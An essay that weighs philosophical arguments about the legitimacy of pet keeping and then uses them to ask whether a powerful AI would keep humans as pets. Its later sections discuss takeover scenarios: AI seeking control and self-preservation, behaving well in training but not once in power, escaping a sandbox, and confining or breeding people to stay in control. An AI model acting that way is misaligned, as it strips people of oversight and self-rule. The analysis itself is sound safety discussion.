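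This explains why many shelters now neuter healthy free-roaming cats and return them to where they were found, instead of keeping or killing them. Caddo Parish did this with 1,265 animals in 2025. The relational approach also places blame more accurately. If someone buys a puppy and gives it up a year later, that person and perhaps the breeder have failed it, but the shelter worker who has to deal with the result did not cause it.

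*The Ethics of Animal Shelters* (2023), edited by the philosophers Valéry Giroux, Angie Pepper and Kristin Voigt, starts from the position of shelter workers. According to GRÉEA, a Quebec research group, the book's guidelines came from a collaboration with the Montreal SPCA, whose staff described the dilemmas that troubled them. The book accepts that killing a healthy animal can be justified given that shelters have too little money and too few homes for their animals.

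Even a justified killing can wrong the animal. If a government gives shelters too little money to care for animals that could have lived well, a worker may have no better option than to kill one, but the animal still has not received what it was owed. The government and the citizens it represents are responsible for that wrong. This view avoids blaming underpaid staff for a shortage they did not create, but it could make the killing too easy to accept. A review of *The Ethics of Animal Shelters* in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics* criticises the book's justification for killing healthy animals and proposes ethical review boards to help shelters decide.

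Best Friends Animal Society estimates that 7 million American households will get a pet in the coming year, and that the country would reach its 90% target if one in 17 of those planning to get a pet adopted from a shelter instead of buying. This suggests that homes for shelter animals are scarce more because of people's choices than because of a lack of room. But a family in Boston that wants a small puppy won't adopt a 70-pound dog in Shreveport, so the total number of households makes the problem look easier than it is.

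Even animal rights campaigners disagree about killing healthy animals. The Point reports that PETA, one of the largest animal rights organisations, has acknowledged killing healthy and adoptable animals for years. The No Kill Advocacy Center wants to make that a crime. A ban would save animals that shelters now kill out of habit or haste. But without more money or homes, it would also leave some animals in kennels indefinitely and push shelters to turn others away.

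### When the owner is gone

In Boller and colleagues' study, the insured and uninsured dogs had the same emergency, and similar proportions of those that had surgery survived. Whether a dog got surgery depended largely on its owner. A pet's best protection is usually one person who wants to keep it and can afford to. The pet can lose that protection even if it hasn't changed, because its owner may die, divorce, lose a job or lose interest.

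War can take the same protection away from many pets at once. *Beyond the battlefield* describes a rise in euthanasia requests in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion. It also notes that British owners had large numbers of pets killed during the Second World War because they feared food shortages and displacement. The historian Hilda Kean estimates that Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs killed in the first week of that war, before any bombs fell on the city. Many of those owners were presumably fond of their animals, and some must have thought they were sparing the animals something worse.

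Animals without owners have some protection because people care about animals in general. In 2025 American shelters and rescue groups found homes for 4.2 million dogs and cats, mostly with people who had never met them. Volunteers foster kittens they do not intend to keep, taxpayers pay for the care of strays, and neutering and release programmes help free-roaming cats that belong to no one. Shelters also kill fewer animals than they used to, and over fifty years this concern has saved millions of lives.

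Most rescued dogs need a new owner. A shelter can feed a dog and treat its injuries, but the dog's future depends on whether a stranger likes the look of it, which is why large dogs wait so long. A relinquished pet has to win someone's affection again, often when it is older, frightened and caged. People who depended on an AI would be in a similar position if it cared only about particular individuals. They would be safer if it cared about everyone, including people it had no special reason to like.

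## Whether the power over pets can be justified

Vets, charities and lawmakers mostly argue about how owners should use their power. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that owners should not have it at all, even if every pet were healthy and loved.

### The right not to be property

The best-known opponents of pet keeping are Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, law professors at Rutgers University. They hold that animals have a basic right not to be property, and that respecting it would mean breeding no more domestic animals. In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, an essay on his website Abolitionist Approach, Francione argues that the law equally protects an owner who treats a dog as one of the family and an owner who keeps it as a guard dog and gives it no affection. Either owner decides how much the dog's interests are worth, much as a car's owner decides how often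 to change the oil.

Francione would object to keeping pets even if the law made owners treat them as they treat their children and let them kill a pet only if it was incurably ill and in great pain. He objects because people have bred these animals to be submissive and to depend on humans for everything. In *Pets* (2012), on the same website, he says that he and his partner would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if all their descendants were sure of a loving home. The couple lived with five rescued dogs at the time, and Francione urges anyone who can to adopt. He thinks people must look after the domestic animals that exist but should not produce any more.

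Most animal rights theorists disagree. According to Healey and Pepper, Christine Korsgaard, Martha Nussbaum and several others think people can keep pets and still respect their rights, provided they treat them much better. One weakness in Francione and Charlton's case is that a legislature can change what ownership involves, as Spain has begun to do. In *Pets and Slavery* (2016), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell adds that people don't regard pets as ordinary property. They would want a man locked up for carving up his dog for fun, but not for carving up his table. This distinction applies to cruelty but not to killing, since British and American owners can still have a healthy pet killed if they find a willing vet.

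The objection to dependence is also disputed. In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reply that humans depend on each other too, and that treating dependence as degrading insults disabled people. Francione answers that societies try to help dependent people become more independent, whereas breeders produce dependent animals on purpose. This is a good answer, but it changes the objection from one against dependence itself to one against deliberately creating it.

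### Healey and Pepper's argument

Healey and Pepper acknowledge a debt to Francione but set property aside. They ask whether the power over pets is legitimate, as people ask about the power of a government. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans have lasting power to direct what pets do, by force, rules or training, and it comes from an institution that people choose to maintain.
2. Such power is legitimate only if those under it have no unanswered moral complaint against it.
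3. Pets have three complaints. People use them for human purposes, deny them control over their own lives, and expose them to needless risk.
4. Nobody has a satisfactory answer to these complaints, so the power is illegitimate and there is strong moral reason to end pet keeping.

Parents and teachers can have power over toddlers that they ought not to have, even though toddlers cannot understand a law or consent to one. So a dog's inability to do either is not enough reason to reject the second step. Nor can anyone justify the power over pets by saying that the pets volunteered.

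The argument is about the institution of pet keeping, so one happy pet does not refute it. It applies to any animal that has preferences and can act on them, which Healey and Pepper think includes hamsters, geckos and koi carp.

### Power for whose sake?

The first complaint rests on the idea that a creature with a life of its own is not available for others to use. A couple who want their house painted may not force a passer-by to help, even if they would gain more than she would lose. Their wish for a painted house is no reason at all for them to have power over her.

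Healey and Pepper conclude that only the interests of those subject to power can justify that power. They call this the subject-focused constraint, and it applies to parents too. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift think parents have a weighty interest in raising children, but that this interest cannot justify parental authority, which has to be good for the child. Similarly, an owner's wish for company cannot justify keeping a dog. Nor can a couple's plan to practise on a puppy before having a baby, or a family's hope that a hamster will teach the children about death. Owners may enjoy such benefits, but only if something else justifies their power.

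Owners' power over pets might be justified because pets need somebody to be in charge of them. Healey and Pepper agree that pets have this need, and say that owners often have a duty to use their power. But they add a rule, the source constraint, that people cannot justify their power by pointing to a need they are culpably responsible for creating.

They illustrate this with a woman called Anna, who pushes a child into a pond. Three bystanders can save the child, but only by following Anna's directions, because she alone knows the area well enough. Anna planned it this way because she craves the feeling of giving orders. Even though the child will drown unless the bystanders obey her, her power over them is not legitimate, because she would not have needed it if she had left the child alone.

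Anna gains power over the bystanders, not over the child she endangered, whereas an owner has power over the dependent animal. This difference probably doesn't weaken the argument. If a man injured his neighbour so badly that she needed a carer, and then appointed himself to the job, his claim to authority over her would be even weaker than Anna's.

Healey and Pepper compare modern citizens, who did not domesticate the dog, to men born in Britain or America in the early nineteenth century. Those men did not create the institutions that gave them power over women, but they were responsible for whether they kept those institutions going. Healey and Pepper accept that responsibility varies, since a breeder does far more to maintain pet keeping than someone who adopts an abandoned greyhound, whose needs other people created.

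The weak point is the word "culpably". Pushing a child into a pond is wrong whatever Anna hopes to gain by it, but breeding a healthy puppy for a good home is not obviously wrong. Healey and Pepper cannot assume that such breeding is wrong, because that is what they are trying to prove.

### Why children are different

Parents also create someone who needs them and then exercise power over that person, and few people think this is wrong. Healey and Pepper reply that parental power needs limits as well. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children should have lasting relationships with adults other than their parents, so that parents do not have a "monopoly of care". But if people may have children, somebody must have power over them. Whatever justifies having children, such as a right over one's own body, does not obviously justify breeding dogs. Healey and Pepper therefore compare pet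 keeping with a world without pets, where nobody would need this power.

Their other reply is that childhood is meant to end. Good parents spend years helping a child become independent, and most people would be appalled by parents who tried to keep a thirty-year-old daughter obedient and helpless. But owners expect a dog to stay under their control until it dies.

The clearest difference between a child and a pet is that the child is expected to become independent, but the importance of this depends on why independence matters. A daughter whose parents still control her as an adult is denied a life she could have run herself. A dog loses something similar only if it too has an interest in running its own life. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities also need others to make decisions for them throughout their lives, and few people would call their carers tyrants for that reason alone.

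### Whether control matters to an animal

Healey and Pepper's second complaint is that owners deny pets control over their own bodies and surroundings. They think such control is itself part of a good life for any animal that acts on its preferences. Their examples include an owner yanking a dog along by its collar, and rodent cages shaped like castles and spaceships, which appeal to children but give the animal little to decide. The owner may say the lead protects the dog from traffic, but Healey and Pepper answer that the dog needs protecting only because people made it live near a busy road.

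In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, the political theorist Cochrane (2009) argues that most animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty. Cochrane thinks liberty in itself makes most humans' lives better, but benefits most animals only instrumentally, by leading to something else that improves their lives, such as pleasure or relief from pain.

His example is Truman Burbank, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*. Truman has a pleasant life with good friends and a loving wife, but he doesn't know they are actors and that his life is a television programme. Most people think this is bad for him even though he is happy. Cochrane argues that it is bad because humans can form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life, and the programme prevents Truman from doing so. Cats, rats and frogs have desires, but there is little evidence that they can reflect on those desires and choose their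 own goals. Restricting them therefore harms them only if it causes something else bad for them, such as pain, boredom or frustration.

Cochrane then compares a dog with a loving owner to a slave with a kind master. The dog can still pursue what it wants, including food, comfort, company and exercise, while the slave cannot decide what to do with her life. Cochrane also rejects the idea that an animal needs freedom to behave naturally. A stag that fights for mates is behaving naturally, but if it loses and is badly injured, the fight was not good for it.

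If Cochrane is right, the law should regulate pet keeping, not abolish it. The regulations would have to be strict, because dogs suffer when left alone and many animals suffer in small enclosures. He would also outlaw keeping great apes, whales and dolphins, in case they can choose their own goals. His defence of pet keeping would not extend to an AI that kept humans, since the humans would be in Truman's position.

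Healey and Pepper reply that control matters to humans for reasons beyond planning a life. Drawing on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, they point out that adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even if it is bad for them and has nothing to do with their plans. People also object to being touched against their will for a more immediate reason than their long-term goals. Control seems to be valuable partly because each individual, human or animal, has to live through their own experiences.

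Cochrane can accept that forcing a dog into a bath makes it worse off, because the dog hates it. He disagrees with Healey and Pepper about animals that do not mind their lack of control. The fact that the beagles wagged their tails more when they had earned a reward does not settle this, since Cochrane can say that control was good for them because they enjoyed it. A better test is a dog whose owner has trained it so thoroughly that it never wants to go where it isn't allowed. Healey and Pepper think that arranging an animal's life so that it has few chances to exercise control sets back its interests, whereas on Cochrane's view a contented dog has lost nothing.

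Intuitions differ about that dog, and no experiment could settle the question. Even if Healey and Pepper are right, an interest in control may not be very strong. Cochrane says it would be absurd to think that putting a nappy on a baby violates her intrinsic interests. Healey and Pepper could reply that the nappy does set back a small interest in control, but that keeping her clean matters more. An owner could say the same about many ordinary restrictions on a dog.

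Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, argues that freedom would be important even if it were only a means to other things. Often nobody knows in advance what those things are, which undermines Cochrane's assumption that people can give them to animals directly. Schmidt borrows an example in which one person can choose among ten careers and another can only teach or do nothing. Both want to teach, but the first is better off if she later changes her mind. Similarly, an owner may know that a cat likes the windowsill now but not what it will like next month, and leaving doors open lets the cat decide. This is a good reason to give pets more freedom, but Schmidt does not think it requires people to stop keeping them.

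### Dependence and risk

Healey and Pepper's third complaint is that power puts pets in danger. The person who has it may not know what is good for the animal, may not care enough, or may use the animal for their own purposes. The survey of flat-faced dogs illustrates the first danger, since many devoted owners did not realise their dogs had trouble breathing.

They draw their account of the danger from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who lists four conditions that make a relationship especially risky. One party has much more power. The weaker party needs something from the relationship to protect its vital interests and cannot get it anywhere else, and the stronger party can choose whether to provide it. Most pets meet all four conditions, including the dogs with bloat whose owners could not pay for surgery.

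Some dependence is unavoidable, but Goodin thinks people should question any that social arrangements create or make worse. For example, wives were traditionally vulnerable because of how society organised marriage. Breeders make pets dependent by selecting docile animals that often cannot meet their own needs, and owners then raise each animal in a way that keeps it from becoming more independent. Since the subject-focused constraint rules out appeals to what owners want, only a benefit to the pets could justify exposing them to the risks of dependence.

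The seriousness of the complaint depends partly on the size of the risk. A typical American pet has only a small chance of dying in a shelter, but neglect at home is probably more common. It also depends on whether people could reduce the risk without ending pet keeping. Publicly funded vets would make a dog less dependent on its owner's money, and a neighbour who knew the dog well could take it in if the owner died. Gheaus's proposal for children would therefore help pets too.

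Chappell thinks the benefits to pets easily justify the power. *Pets and Power* (Healey, 2025), a short version of Healey's argument for general readers, gives a dog tied to a lamppost as one example of a pet's loss of control. In *Don't Void Your Pets* (2025), Chappell replies that a few minutes tied to a lamppost hardly make a dog's life not worth living. He thinks an owner's guardianship is justified if life with humans is good for the animal overall and is also the best life realistically available to it. He would much rather be reborn as a well-kept pet than as a starving stray with parasites.

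This reply satisfies the subject-focused constraint, because it appeals only to the animal's interests. But it justifies keeping a pet only when both conditions hold. Life with humans is probably good for most dogs, but it may not be for a pug that struggles to breathe or a rabbit alone in a hutch. So Chappell's argument supports keeping pets well, and many owners don't keep them well.

The second condition is open to an objection based on the source constraint. A stray's life is often terrible, but people are partly to blame for that, as they were in West Bengal. Healey and Pepper would say that humans cannot justify their power by pointing to bad alternatives they created. The two sides largely agree that a dog that already exists needs a good home, whoever is to blame, but they disagree about whether people should breed more dogs.

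### Animals that would not otherwise exist

A puppy that people choose not to breed will never exist, even as a stray or a wolf. In *Pets and Slavery*, Chappell uses this point against Francione and Charlton, arguing that a right has to protect some interest of the animal that has it. Since Francione and Charlton do not want to release dogs into the wild, the only way to respect a dog's right against domestication would be to make sure that the dog never existed, which does nothing for a dog whose life would have been happy. Chappell compares this right to a human right not to be exposed to oxygen, and adds that a happy dog would waive the right if it could understand it.

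Breeding pets with health problems raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If a pug has trouble breathing but its life is still worth living, its breeder has not made it worse off. The breeder could have mated different dogs and produced a puppy with a longer muzzle, but that would have been a different puppy, and this pug would not have existed. Yet most people would say the breeder did something wrong. If they are right, either someone can wrong an animal without making it worse off, or the breeder's act was wrong for some other reason.

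An example from Francione suggests the first answer. Suppose scientists could create humans who would always be dependent, to serve as companions or do jobs around the house. He expects most people to reject this absolutely, and they probably would, even if the created people were happy. Chappell says slavery is wrong even for a happy slave because it stunts the slave's capacity for rational autonomy. That cannot explain what is wrong with creating people who never had the capacity. A defender of pet keeping could say the revulsion is useful because it protects other people from abuse, but many would think the scientists had wronged the people they made.

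If so, the first of Healey and Pepper's complaints can hold despite the puzzle. Creating an animal in order to have power over it could wrong the animal even if its life is good, just as creating the companions could wrong them.

The third complaint is harder to defend. A risk is usually objectionable because there was a safer option, but there was no safer life for this puppy. Healey and Pepper compare pet keeping with a world without pets, but no puppy would be safer in that world because none would exist.

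The complaint about control is straightforward when an owner could have given the same animal more freedom. An owner who keeps a hamster in a tiny cage makes it worse off than it would have been in a large one. But this only shows that hamsters need larger cages, not that people should stop breeding them.

None of this gives people a duty to breed pets. Many philosophers think that nobody wrongs a possible animal by failing to create it. A person could therefore consistently think that keeping happy pets is permissible and that letting them die out by no longer breeding them would wrong no animal. Chappell would still regard the loss of so many good lives as bad.

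### Abolition or citizenship

Healey and Pepper conclude that people have a strong moral reason to abolish pet keeping. They add that the harm pets do to wildlife and the climate strengthens the case. They doubt that reform could make the power legitimate, because people want to choose their pets, be loved and obeyed by them, and have them fit in with human life. They do not object to other kinds of relationships between people and animals.

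They do not say how pet keeping should end. The obvious method is to sterilise every pet, but that would be a drastic use of the power they object to. Nussbaum, Donaldson and Kymlicka all criticise abolition for this reason. Healey and Pepper reply that people who keep pets have to control their breeding anyway. They also argue that even if abolition is not feasible, that does not make pet keeping just.

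*Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson, 2014) argues that humans should keep their relationship with domestic animals but make them citizens. Dogs and wolves have the same basic moral status, but humans owe dogs more because they brought dogs into their society and made them dependent. When a society has brought in human beings as a subordinate caste, justice requires it to make them full members, not to expel them, and Kymlicka and Donaldson think the same is true of domestic animals. Domestication also makes citizenship possible because it depends on trust and communication between humans and animals, whereas humans could not share a society with spitting cobras.

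Kymlicka and Donaldson illustrate the idea with two oxen, Bill and Lou, which ploughed fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured a leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers, although a nearby sanctuary had offered to take them for free. Some animal rights advocates thought the oxen should never have worked at all. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the oxen could have been members of a fair community, in which they worked in safe conditions and then retired.

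In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka says that power over animals can be legitimate if they have the same rights as humans to protection, social provision and a say in how society works. People would have to help animals exercise that last right by paying attention to what they do and seem to want, as they do for young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Animal citizens would also have duties. A dog would have to learn not to bite people or jump up at them, as members of any society must learn not to impose too much on others. Animals might contribute through work that suits them, such as sheep grazing around solar panels.

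Owners would have to give up a great deal:

- **Deciding whether a pet lives.** An owner could not have a healthy animal killed because it was inconvenient.
- **Refusing treatment because of the cost.** Animals would have a right to health care. A British party called Animals Count! proposed an "NHS for animals" at the 2010 general election. Taxpayers would presumably have to pay for it.
- **Selling or giving away a pet at will.** Kymlicka and Donaldson think animals have a right to an identity based on stable relationships, which people disrupt when they pass an animal from one owner to another.
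- **Neutering for convenience.** Their objection to coercive control over reproduction implies that an owner would need a better reason.
- **Keeping a pet that wants to leave.** People could not force domestic animals out of society, but they would have to let them explore other ways of living.

Cats would be a particular problem because they are carnivores. Kymlicka and Donaldson hold that all sentient animals have a right to life, so people could not kill chickens to feed their cats. Owners would have to find another source of the nutrients that cats normally get from meat.

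Donaldson has since developed the idea of participation further in Meijer's interview *Doing Politics with Animals*, where she rejects the view that humans should treat animals as wards and decide everything for them. She thinks legitimate politics depends on trust, a sense of belonging and willing participation, not on a contract that only some humans could understand. Animals can show which arrangements they prefer by living in them. For example, when tuberculosis killed the aggressive, high-ranking males in a troop of olive baboons, the survivors developed a more peaceful way of life and maintained it. An owner could do the same on a small scale by letting a dog try different homes or companions and seeing where it chose to stay.

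Francione dismisses this kind of theory as a way to keep exploiting animals in a more limited form. That is too harsh, given how much owners would lose. Citizenship would also answer much of the complaint about risk, because an animal with a right to food, shelter and medicine would no longer depend on one person's goodwill. But animals would still rely on humans to uphold those rights, since they can't protest, strike or rebel as human citizens can when they lose theirs.

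## Whether a powerful AI would keep humans, and on what terms

For an AI to keep people much as people keep dogs, four things would all have to be true:

1. The AI gains final control, so that no person or institution can overrule it.
2. It values humans, or something that humans supply.
3. Keeping the humans who already exist serves that value better than replacing or altering them.
4. It keeps them well.

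Here an AI "values" or "wants" something if it reliably steers events towards that thing, whether or not it feels anything. If an AI has total control over people and no use for them, they are at its mercy, which is why Minsky thought humans would be lucky to end up as pets.

If each of the four conditions had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the last three are closely linked. Suppose an AI in control has a one in ten chance of caring about people for their own sake, and that such an AI would almost certainly keep them and treat them well. The chance that the last three conditions all hold is then about 10%. Treating them as three independent one-in-ten chances would give only 0.1%. Most of the dispute is therefore about where such care might come from, and whether anything else could take its place.

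### Gaining control, and having a reason to keep people

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023, told a conference in August 2025 that any smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Both would help with almost any task, since an AI cannot finish a job if somebody switches it off.

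Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses dogs to argue the opposite. Blind natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders have selected against aggression in dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly. If developers choose which AIs to build on, they might get friendly AIs in the same way.

Breeders can select only for traits they notice. They can select against biting because they see it, but those who bred dogs for short faces also gave them narrow airways. Developers see how an AI behaves in training and testing, and it may behave well there for reasons that would no longer apply if it gained power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue similarly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone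 Dies*, that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The escape was far less serious than an attempt to take control of the world, but it suggests that developers cannot yet reliably contain an AI.

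As for the second condition, weaker creatures have won the affection of stronger ones before. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) points out that babies and dogs already get more intelligent beings to serve them. Dogs evolved alongside humans and made humans fond of them, and owners now buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery.

Dogs had two advantages that people would lack with a powerful AI. Humans already felt tenderness towards anything that looked like a baby, and dogs had thousands of years to benefit from it. An AI has no such instinct unless training gives it one. But people have an advantage that wolves lacked, because they design the AI and can try to train it to care about them.

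### An AI that loves symmetry

Some people hope that an AI would keep humans because they are useful for a goal unrelated to human welfare. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought an AI that valued simple explanations would love humans because they are good at finding such explanations. Elon Musk's company xAI has planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, expecting that it would then want people around. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares test this hope by imagining an AI that loves symmetry, which sounds like a less flattering goal.

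Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued symmetry could do better than keep humans, even though humans are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels. It could rearrange the atoms in human bodies into something far more symmetrical, and turn car factories into factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

Suppose the AI has an odd idea of symmetry that ranks humans very highly. The people alive today are still not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person repeatedly, or engineer more symmetrical ones. Even if it kept ordinary humans, it could keep more of them with the same resources by packing them into something like a farm than by letting them wander about.

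The evidence comes from farming, where hens exist in huge numbers, often in miserable conditions, because people have no better way to get eggs. Farmers have replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with some that lay faster and others whose breasts grow so large that the birds cannot walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their mates, because too much money depends on the calves. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows.

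Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would not keep people alive for long, let alone happy and free, unless it cared about them directly.

How people treat pets supports this conclusion. The hunter who wanted his blind dog killed valued the dog for its work, which another dog could do better. The owner who gets up at night for an incontinent old dog could replace it with a healthier one, but she wants that particular dog. Buyers who valued flat faces got dogs with flatter faces, which made it harder for the dogs to breathe.

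The argument is less secure about timing, because it assumes an AI that can make almost anything with fewer resources than it would take to get it from humans. An AI with control but more modest abilities might need people for years, as farmers still need cows. Some goals unrelated to welfare might also require actual people rather than substitutes. An AI might value people as part of human history, much as a museum values an original Rembrandt over a better-looking copy. It might then preserve them but keep them confined.

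### Care without self-rule

Even an AI that cared about human welfare might fail the third condition. If it wanted as much happiness as possible, it could decide to replace today's population with people who are easier to please. To meet the condition, it would have to care about the people who already exist, as an owner loves her own dog and not just dogs in general.

A powerful AI might keep humans but see no value in their governing themselves, which is the case closest to a well-kept pet. *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet*, a forum post, considers what people should think if developers knew how to make an AI care enough to keep humans as pets, but not how to make it care more. The post argues that a happy pet is better off than a dead human. Many people today depend on others, and their lives still have value. Most people also began life in the care of parents who were much more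 powerful than they were.

Preferring life as a pet seems right if the only alternative is extinction. But the post also considers people who still have time to halt AI development until they know how to build something better. That preference doesn't settle whether they should halt, which depends on whether a halt is feasible and whether it would itself raise the risk of extinction.

Such an AI might come about because developers can measure whether people are healthy, safe and satisfied much more easily than whether they are running their own lives. Training could therefore reward health, safety and satisfaction but miss autonomy. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that developers could get so close and miss only autonomy. But they also argue that niceness does not lie on a single scale, which means an AI could have some human-like values and lack others entirely.

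### A mother or an owner

Hinton argues that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead try to secure its care directly, by giving it something like a mother's concern for her baby. "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me," he said at the August 2025 conference. His only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

Hinton also argues that the concern would last, because most of these AIs would not want their babies to die and so would not want to get rid of it. For the same reason, a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her child. This is a good argument, but it applies equally to a flawed version of the instinct. An AI that had learned to put people's safety above everything else would want to keep doing so.

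Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how anyone could build such an instinct. At a later conference in Toronto, he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

The word "control" overstates a baby's power over its mother. A baby can get her out of bed by crying, but only because she cares that it is crying. It cannot refuse a vaccination or veto a move to another city. A dog whining at the back door has much the same power over an attentive owner. Hinton is open about this. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother".

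The mother in Hinton's analogy has different motives from many pet owners. She wants the baby to do well for its own sake, and she didn't pick it for its looks. An ordinary mother also expects her child to grow up, argue with her and perhaps one day take charge of her care. But one of Hinton's slides in Toronto described AIs that want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". If people never catch up with the AI, its power over them will last as long as an owner's power over a pet. A parent is therefore the better model of why such an AI would look after people, but the arrangement they would live under would be closer to pet ownership.

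Mothers also love their own children more than other people's. Hinton expects maternal AIs to protect humans from rogue AIs, so it would matter which humans they regarded as their children. If each AI were devoted to the customers of one company or the citizens of one country, it might treat everyone else the way a family with its own dog treats a stray.

### What the practices of pet keeping would mean for people

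A keeper might adopt some of the practices of pet owners and not others, because they follow from different motives.

An AI that bred humans would be deciding what future people are like. *Are we the Wolves now?*, another forum post, suggests that it might favour people who are docile, calm, specialised for certain tasks or need few resources. Ordinary selection would be slow, since four generations take about eight years in dogs but a century or more in humans, though gene editing and artificial wombs could speed it up. Breeding might begin innocently, with matchmaking or the prevention of inherited disease. For people to end up like pugs, the keeper would have to care more about some trait than about the people who have it, but a keeper that cared only about health might still edit a great many embryos. Some parents already test embryos to avoid a serious disease, so the crucial change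 would be that the AI decides instead of the parents.

A kind keeper might find it harder to avoid limiting human births than to avoid selective breeding. If it supplied all the food and medicine, it could add a contraceptive instead of using surgery, or it could require a permit to have children. Governments have limited births too, most famously under China's one-child policy. The keeper would have reason to do so only if people wanted more children than it wanted them to have. If it set aside a fixed amount of resources for humans and insisted on a high standard of living for each, those resources would support a limited number of people, and doubling the resources per person would halve that number. A keeper that didn't mind poverty would have less reason to interfere. Still, people in many rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves, so the limit might never be reached.

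Confinement would probably be loose. People might have a pleasant region to live in, or be free to go anywhere on the planet but have no access to laboratories and powerful computers. An AI could confine people to keep them safe, as owners do with indoor cats, or to protect itself. Unlike dogs, which cannot build a rival to their owner, humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, or find a way to switch off the first. Almost any AI that wanted to stay in control would have a reason to prevent that, however fond of people it was.

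An AI that cared about people's health but not about their refusals would treat them without consent. A vet can't explain chemotherapy to a dog, so someone has to decide for it. An AI could easily explain chemotherapy to a person and ask, so it would not have the vet's excuse if it treated competent adults by force. An AI that valued people only moderately might instead let them die when the cure used too much of something it wanted more, much as dogs have died of bloat because their owners could not pay for treatment.

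An AI would most easily dispose of people if it valued them only for what they supplied. Once something else supplied it better, the AI could kill them or stop providing for them. It might also hand them over to another AI, but there might be no equivalent of an animal shelter, and people whose families had relied on the AI for generations might not know how to grow food. An AI that loved particular people would not have this reason to dispose of them, though it might kill someone in great pain without waiting to be asked. Some owners give up pets after a divorce or the loss of a job, which would not happen to an AI. But a newer system might replace it and not love the same people.

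### Objections and outside help

People can say what is wrong, which should make them easier to keep well than dogs. In Packer's survey, more than half of the flat-faced dogs with serious breathing trouble belonged to owners who had not noticed a problem. A person who couldn't breathe properly would tell the AI. People can also say that they are comfortable but object to being locked in, which no dog can express clearly. Owners' ignorance is one of the main causes of harm to pets, and speech would remove that cause for people if the AI cared about them.

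An objection would do much less if the keeper did not care about it. A more intelligent keeper could also change what people say. Hinton has suggested that a superintelligent AI could manage humans as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets. Breeding people for calm over a few generations would also work, and the absence of complaints would then prove very little.

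The other difference is a disadvantage for humans. A neighbour can report a neglected dog, an inspector can take it away and a court can punish its owner. These people all belong to the owner's species and are about as powerful as the owner. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about farms, which come under pressure because campaigners care directly about hens and have some power. The hens could not have applied that pressure themselves.

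Humans kept by an AI that met their needs and had final control over their lives might have no third party to appeal to. The most plausible candidates are other AIs. In *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, a forum discussion, one commenter describes the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as house pets of the vast machine Minds that look after them. In one of the novels, *Excession*, the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, which gives humans some protection. But Banks was free to make his Minds considerate. Real AIs of equal power might restrain one another, or they might agree among themselves about what to do with humans, much as people have agreed about cattle.

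The loss of outside protection probably matters more than the ability to speak, because speech mostly helps people whose keeper is already willing to listen.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also end up in the position of pets without any AI deciding to put them there. Jones's lecture describes several such lives, which differ mainly in how much a person can still refuse. In a cat's life, AI helps people without supervising them, and they can walk away from it. In a reptile's life, people have choices, but only within carefully designed limits. In a dog's life, AI orders the groceries, detects illness before symptoms appear and arranges a social life, while people gradually lose the ability to provide for themselves. In a bird's life, people are safe but live in a system too rigid for their abilities. In a fish's life, they depend on an entirely artificial world and stay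 healthy only as long as nothing in that world goes wrong.

Jones thinks companies already sell early versions of these lives, such as systems that analyse babies' cries and track employees' moods. A person could start with a cat's life and slip into a dog's without choosing to, because each service is convenient and unused skills fade.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how the same thing could happen to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

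AI could remove the second reason. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, so each company has an incentive to hand over more decisions. Once AI does most of the work, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The deliberate controls then weaken too. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' labor, and an AI-run police force could predict a protest and prevent it.

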